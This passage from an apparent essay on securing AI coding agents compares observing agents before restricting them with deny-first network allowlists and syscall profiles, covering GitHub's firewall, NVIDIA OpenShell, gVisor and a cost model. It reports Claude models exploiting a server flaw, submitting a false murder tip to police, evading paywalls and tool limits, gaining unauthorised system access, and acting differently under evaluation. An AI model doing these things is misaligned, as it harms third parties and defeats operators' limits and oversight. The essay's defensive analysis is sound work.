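2. Wrong blocks cost work, and people who lose work to a policy stop trusting it.
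3. Any harm the agent does during observation is tolerable.
4. The record predicts what the agent will need later.

The argument depends on all four. For example, an operator who could write a good policy today would have little reason to leave the agent unrestricted for two weeks, even if those weeks turned out to be harmless.

### Default lists for network access

Kubernetes warns that identifying the privileges a workload needs "can be difficult", and it is even harder for an agent. But most coding agents use the same few package registries and language tools, so one person who knows those tools can write a starting allowlist for thousands of agents.

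GitHub Agentic Workflows takes this approach to network access. According to GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide*, a workflow's author lists the groups of hosts it may reach, such as `defaults` for basic infrastructure, `python` or `node`. The `python` group includes both the package index and the separate host that stores the package files, so the author can't forget one of them. GitHub advises starting with `defaults` and adding groups after the firewall blocks something. If it blocks `registry.npmjs.org`, the log analysis suggests adding `node`. If a workflow needs no outside access, its author can turn it all off, and the workflow can still reach its model.

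By default, workflows run in strict mode, which accepts only these groups. It rejects even `pypi.org` and tells the author to write `python` instead. The coding agent would manage with groups until its monthly release, which needs a signing service that no group contains. Its configuration might then look like this:

```yaml
strict: false
network:
  allowed:
    - defaults
    - github
    - python
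    - "signing.example.com"
```

The first line turns off strict mode for the workflow, so the compiler would also accept any other host that someone added later. The last line also permits subdomains of the signing host, even without a wildcard. Groups permit more than most agents use. The `python` group, for example, covers conda, a second package system, even if the agent doesn't need it.

General lists also miss hosts, but the agents that Davidovich and colleagues tested could nearly always work around the missing hosts. An incomplete list may therefore do less damage than you would expect from what it omits.

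### A general syscall profile

Docker has long used one allowlist for all containers by default. AWF, the firewall project behind GitHub's agentic workflows, now does something similar for agents, after first trying a different approach.

In December 2025, GitHub's coding agent Copilot proposed *feat: add no-new-privileges and ptrace syscall blocking*, which extended AWF's blocklist to ptrace and two calls that read and write another process's memory. The stated reason was that the container also had a network-administration privilege, which made such calls more dangerous. A maintainer merged the change in January. By March, the project's profile allowed every call outside a short blocklist, and *Daily Security Review and Threat Modeling* (2026) rated it weaker than Docker's default. A custom profile replaces Docker's default, so an attempt to block a few extra calls had probably unblocked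 others, such as `bpf`, which loads programs into the kernel.

Three days after that review, *feat(docker): switch seccomp profile to deny-by-default* (Mossaka, 2026) replaced the blocklist with an allowlist of about 340 syscalls. The list covers development tools such as git, npm and curl, and languages including Python, Java, Rust and Go. It also permits `mount`, because the container needs it during setup. The profile still explicitly blocks `ptrace` and the calls that load kernel modules or restart the machine.

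Mossaka describes no observation period or audit. The project relied on automated tests instead and merged the change about an hour after the proposal. Twelve new tests checked the profile's structure, such as whether it denies by default and includes essential calls. More usefully, a build suite compiled or tested 18 projects from eight language ecosystems, and all 18 passed. One other automated check failed, but only because a web-search tool was missing. The builds ran with enforcement already on, but such a short trial could miss a program that uses an unusual call.

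The profile has 340 entries, about as many as Docker's default and nearly three times the 125 in the four-run example. It therefore leaves more of the kernel open to attack than a generated profile might. The difference may be small for a coding agent, because its container resembles the general-purpose images that BEACON excluded as offering little prospect of reducing the attack surface.

AWF's profile blocks ptrace, so the coding agent's debugger would never work under it. A profile generated from an ordinary week would block the debugger too, but only because no test crashed that week and the debugger never ran. AWF's maintainers chose to block ptrace and gave a reason, so a team that disagrees knows what to reconsider. Python's built-in debugger would still work, because it runs inside the interpreter without ptrace.

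An operator can enforce a broad policy on the first day and then use observation to narrow it. The claim that nobody can write a policy in advance is therefore true only of narrow policies.

### What a wrong block costs

Even a broad policy sometimes blocks legitimate work, and users can respond by removing the protection. During the `clone3` failures, some turned seccomp off altogether. Kumar also attributes the many stalled audits to fear of broken builds.

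NVIDIA's OpenShell denies first and makes each block easy to fix. *Which sandbox runtime blocks unauthorized agent network connections during development by default?* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes this approach as "No permissive mode required". OpenShell's community image comes with a policy for Claude Code and common development work, such as installing packages and using git. OpenShell blocks every other connection from the start, and the developer adds missing hosts from the live log of denials.

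For a developer at the terminal, this is nearly as convenient as audit mode, and the agent never has open access to the internet. It works less well when nobody is there. Suppose a nightly build contacts three unlisted hosts in turn and stops if it can't reach one. Audit mode would reveal all three hosts in one night. Under live denial, with one correction each morning, the build would fail on a different host each night for three nights and first succeed on the fourth.

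Live correction also suits network rules much better than syscall profiles, because a running process can't loosen its seccomp filter. OpenShell sensibly uses a fixed syscall filter instead of trying to learn one. If every correction to a syscall profile requires a new container, it is better to start with a broad profile that seldom needs correcting.

OpenShell is also less strict than its slogan suggests, because by default it only logs violations of its rules about individual web requests. An operator can therefore start by denying all hosts except the permitted ones and still observe which requests the agent sends to those.

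People are more likely to tolerate a block they can see and understand. Copilot's cloud agent reports blocked requests in its pull requests, where the reviewer can connect a missing feature to the firewall. If the agent had delivered worse code without reporting the block, the reviewer would have blamed the model.

### Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure

Observation is only acceptable if the agent does little harm in the meantime. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, is useful evidence on this point because it describes what its Claude models did while the company was recording them. The actions fell into four categories:

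- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages

Anthropic found that these cases had "minimal real-world impact". The best-documented one took place on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in a form there with false information about an unsolved murder.

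The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the centre that vets tips. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October.

The harm was small, which supporters of observing first can cite, but this was partly because the police had a spam filter, which Anthropic didn't control. The delay in discovery is a more serious problem. An operator who observes for 14 days and then reviews the record relies on the review to find anything bad, but discovery in this case took about five times that long. A policy generated in the meantime could have permitted the behaviour, and the operator might have started enforcing it before anyone noticed.

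An even longer delay appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The search had missed some transcripts, so the fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. It found no further cases of similar severity, but few operators could run a search on that scale.

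A deny-first policy would have been easy to write for those evaluations, since the models weren't supposed to reach the internet. But the policy would also have had to be enforced, and a simple attempt to connect to an outside server from inside the environment would have exposed the mistake.

The Philadelphia case is harder. The agent's job was to visit random websites, so no list of hosts could have separated the police form from an acceptable page. Allowing only GET requests would have stopped most form submissions, because forms that send information to a site normally use POST. But a policy generated from the agent's behaviour might well have permitted POST, since the example tasks naturally involved submitting forms.

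These cases probably overstate the risk of observing an ordinary agent, because the models in the four cybersecurity incidents ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products and their task was to attack computer systems. But intentional internet access can also cause trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet and it took unauthorised actions there.

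The disclosure also points to a risk of denying first. Fortune quotes Anthropic as attributing most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. A stricter policy blocks more actions, and the agent may try to work around each block. Denying first therefore requires controls that the agent can't change, and someone has to check what it does after a block.

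Anthropic responded by turning off internet access for Claude in all internal testing. The ban lasts until the company has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviours like these" (quoted in The Straits Times). Testing can continue under such a ban, at least for tasks that work offline. The coding agent would need an internal copy of its repositories and packages to keep working under one.

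### Whether the record predicts later behaviour

An operator could avoid the harm by observing the agent in a test run with copied repositories and fake credentials. However, the agent may behave differently when the work is real.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in production. During each long task, the agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable production situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often expressed a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

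Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. A correct description of what the evaluation was meant to measure and an incorrect one both shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

A record of real work is preferable where it is safe to collect, because if the coding agent takes a staged crash for a test of its resourcefulness, it might try mirrors and tools that it would leave alone in production, and these would enter the baseline. Hsu and Arnesen measured how agents handled safety-related decisions, not which hosts or syscalls they used, so the effect on a generated policy could be small. A simple precaution is to word rehearsal tasks exactly like real requests, with no hint about what the operator hopes to see.

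Even a record of real work can mislead when tasks or models change. Supporters of observing first can fairly reply that a default list also relies on the past, because its author included the hosts that Python projects have needed so far. Past runs are a decent guide for repeated tasks, since Bühler and colleagues found that runs of the same task usually resembled each other. They are least useful for an agent that receives a different kind of request every day.

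### gVisor and small virtual machines

The choice matters less for syscalls if the agent already has stronger isolation. gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, runs a second kernel as an ordinary program between the agent and the real kernel. This second kernel handles the agent's syscalls itself and makes a much smaller set of calls to the real one, restricted by its own seccomp filter. A small virtual machine, such as one run by Amazon's Firecracker, gives the agent a complete kernel of its own.

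In an ordinary container, a profile that blocks the socket used by Copy Fail protects the kernel that every container shares. Under gVisor, the request for that socket goes to gVisor's kernel and never reaches the flawed code in the host. In a virtual machine with a vulnerable kernel, the attack could succeed, but it would alter only the files held in that machine's memory. The attacker would need another flaw, in the virtual machine software, to reach the host.

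A per-agent profile would then mainly protect whatever else is inside the virtual machine. That can still matter, because a program that takes over the kernel can switch off the proxy that enforces the network policy if it runs there too, and can reach any stored credentials or another user's task. If each task has its own virtual machine and the proxy runs outside it, an attacker who takes over the kernel gains little that the hijacked agent didn't already have. A general profile is then enough, and weeks of observation to shorten it would be hard to justify.

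Under gVisor, a profile limits the calls a program can use to attack gVisor's own kernel. The benefit is smaller there because gVisor's host filter is still another barrier. gVisor also has a separate setting for loading a container's seccomp profile, so an operator who relies on a profile should test that it works.

Stronger isolation also makes it easier to permit rare legitimate actions. If the coding agent runs in its own virtual machine, the operator can allow ptrace without having to predict when a test will crash, because an attack through that call would endanger only that machine.

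Some programs run slowly or not at all under gVisor, and each virtual machine needs memory for its own kernel. An operator who must instead use ordinary containers benefits most from a carefully generated profile.

Network rules keep nearly all their value in every case. An agent in a perfectly isolated virtual machine can still upload source code or submit a false police tip if the machine has an open internet connection. The actions in Anthropic's October disclosure involved websites, servers and online data, which an agent can reach through the ordinary network calls that a coding agent's system-call profile has to permit. An operator with limited time should therefore spend most of it on the network policy and enforce that policy outside the virtual machine.

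### Choosing for a particular agent

The stakes and the cost of a failed run can be compared directly. Let *q* be the chance that a task includes a harmful action which the policy would have blocked, and *H* the cost of that harm. Let *b* be the chance that the policy wrongly breaks a task, and *C* the cost of a broken task. During the first weeks, observing is cheaper than denying if

*qH* < *bC*

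Suppose, using invented figures, that a first policy would break 5% of the coding agent's bug fixes, and each failure costs $20 in computing and a developer's time. Wrong blocks then cost an average of $1 per task. If one task in 10,000 includes a harmful action, observing first is cheaper as long as the harm costs less than $10,000. A stolen test credential would cost less than that, while a stolen production key could easily cost more. For a release build whose failure costs $5,000, the limit would be $2.5 million at the same rates. Observing first therefore makes more sense when a failed task is expensive, and denying first makes more sense when the agent can reach valuable secrets.

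*q* is the hardest number to estimate. Even after 300 tasks without a harmful action, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1%, 100 times the rate in the example. Reducing *H* is usually easier. The operator can make observation acceptable without knowing *q* by using fake credentials, denying access to production systems and blocking known malicious hosts.

Observing first is most useful when an agent does a moderate range of recurring tasks, because a written list will have gaps that a few weeks of observation can fill. If the agent does one narrow job, such as updating a documentation site, someone can list its few destinations in an afternoon, and denying first has almost no downside. If every request is different, the record of observed behavior keeps growing but never becomes a good guide to the next task. That agent is better off with general lists, strong isolation and a person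 who can approve exceptions quickly.

Being able to rehearse an agent's tasks offline is a reason to combine observing first with denying first. The coding agent's operator can replay old tasks on an isolated copy of the repositories and packages, use the record to correct a general allowlist, and enforce that list from the first real task. Narrower rules, such as the one that permits cloning but not pushing, can run in audit mode while the general list is enforced. An agent that works with live services, for example by negotiating with customers or filling in other companies' forms, is much harder to rehearse. If its mistakes would also be serious, it should start with very few permissions and have a person approve each new one, even though many of its early tasks will fail or wait.
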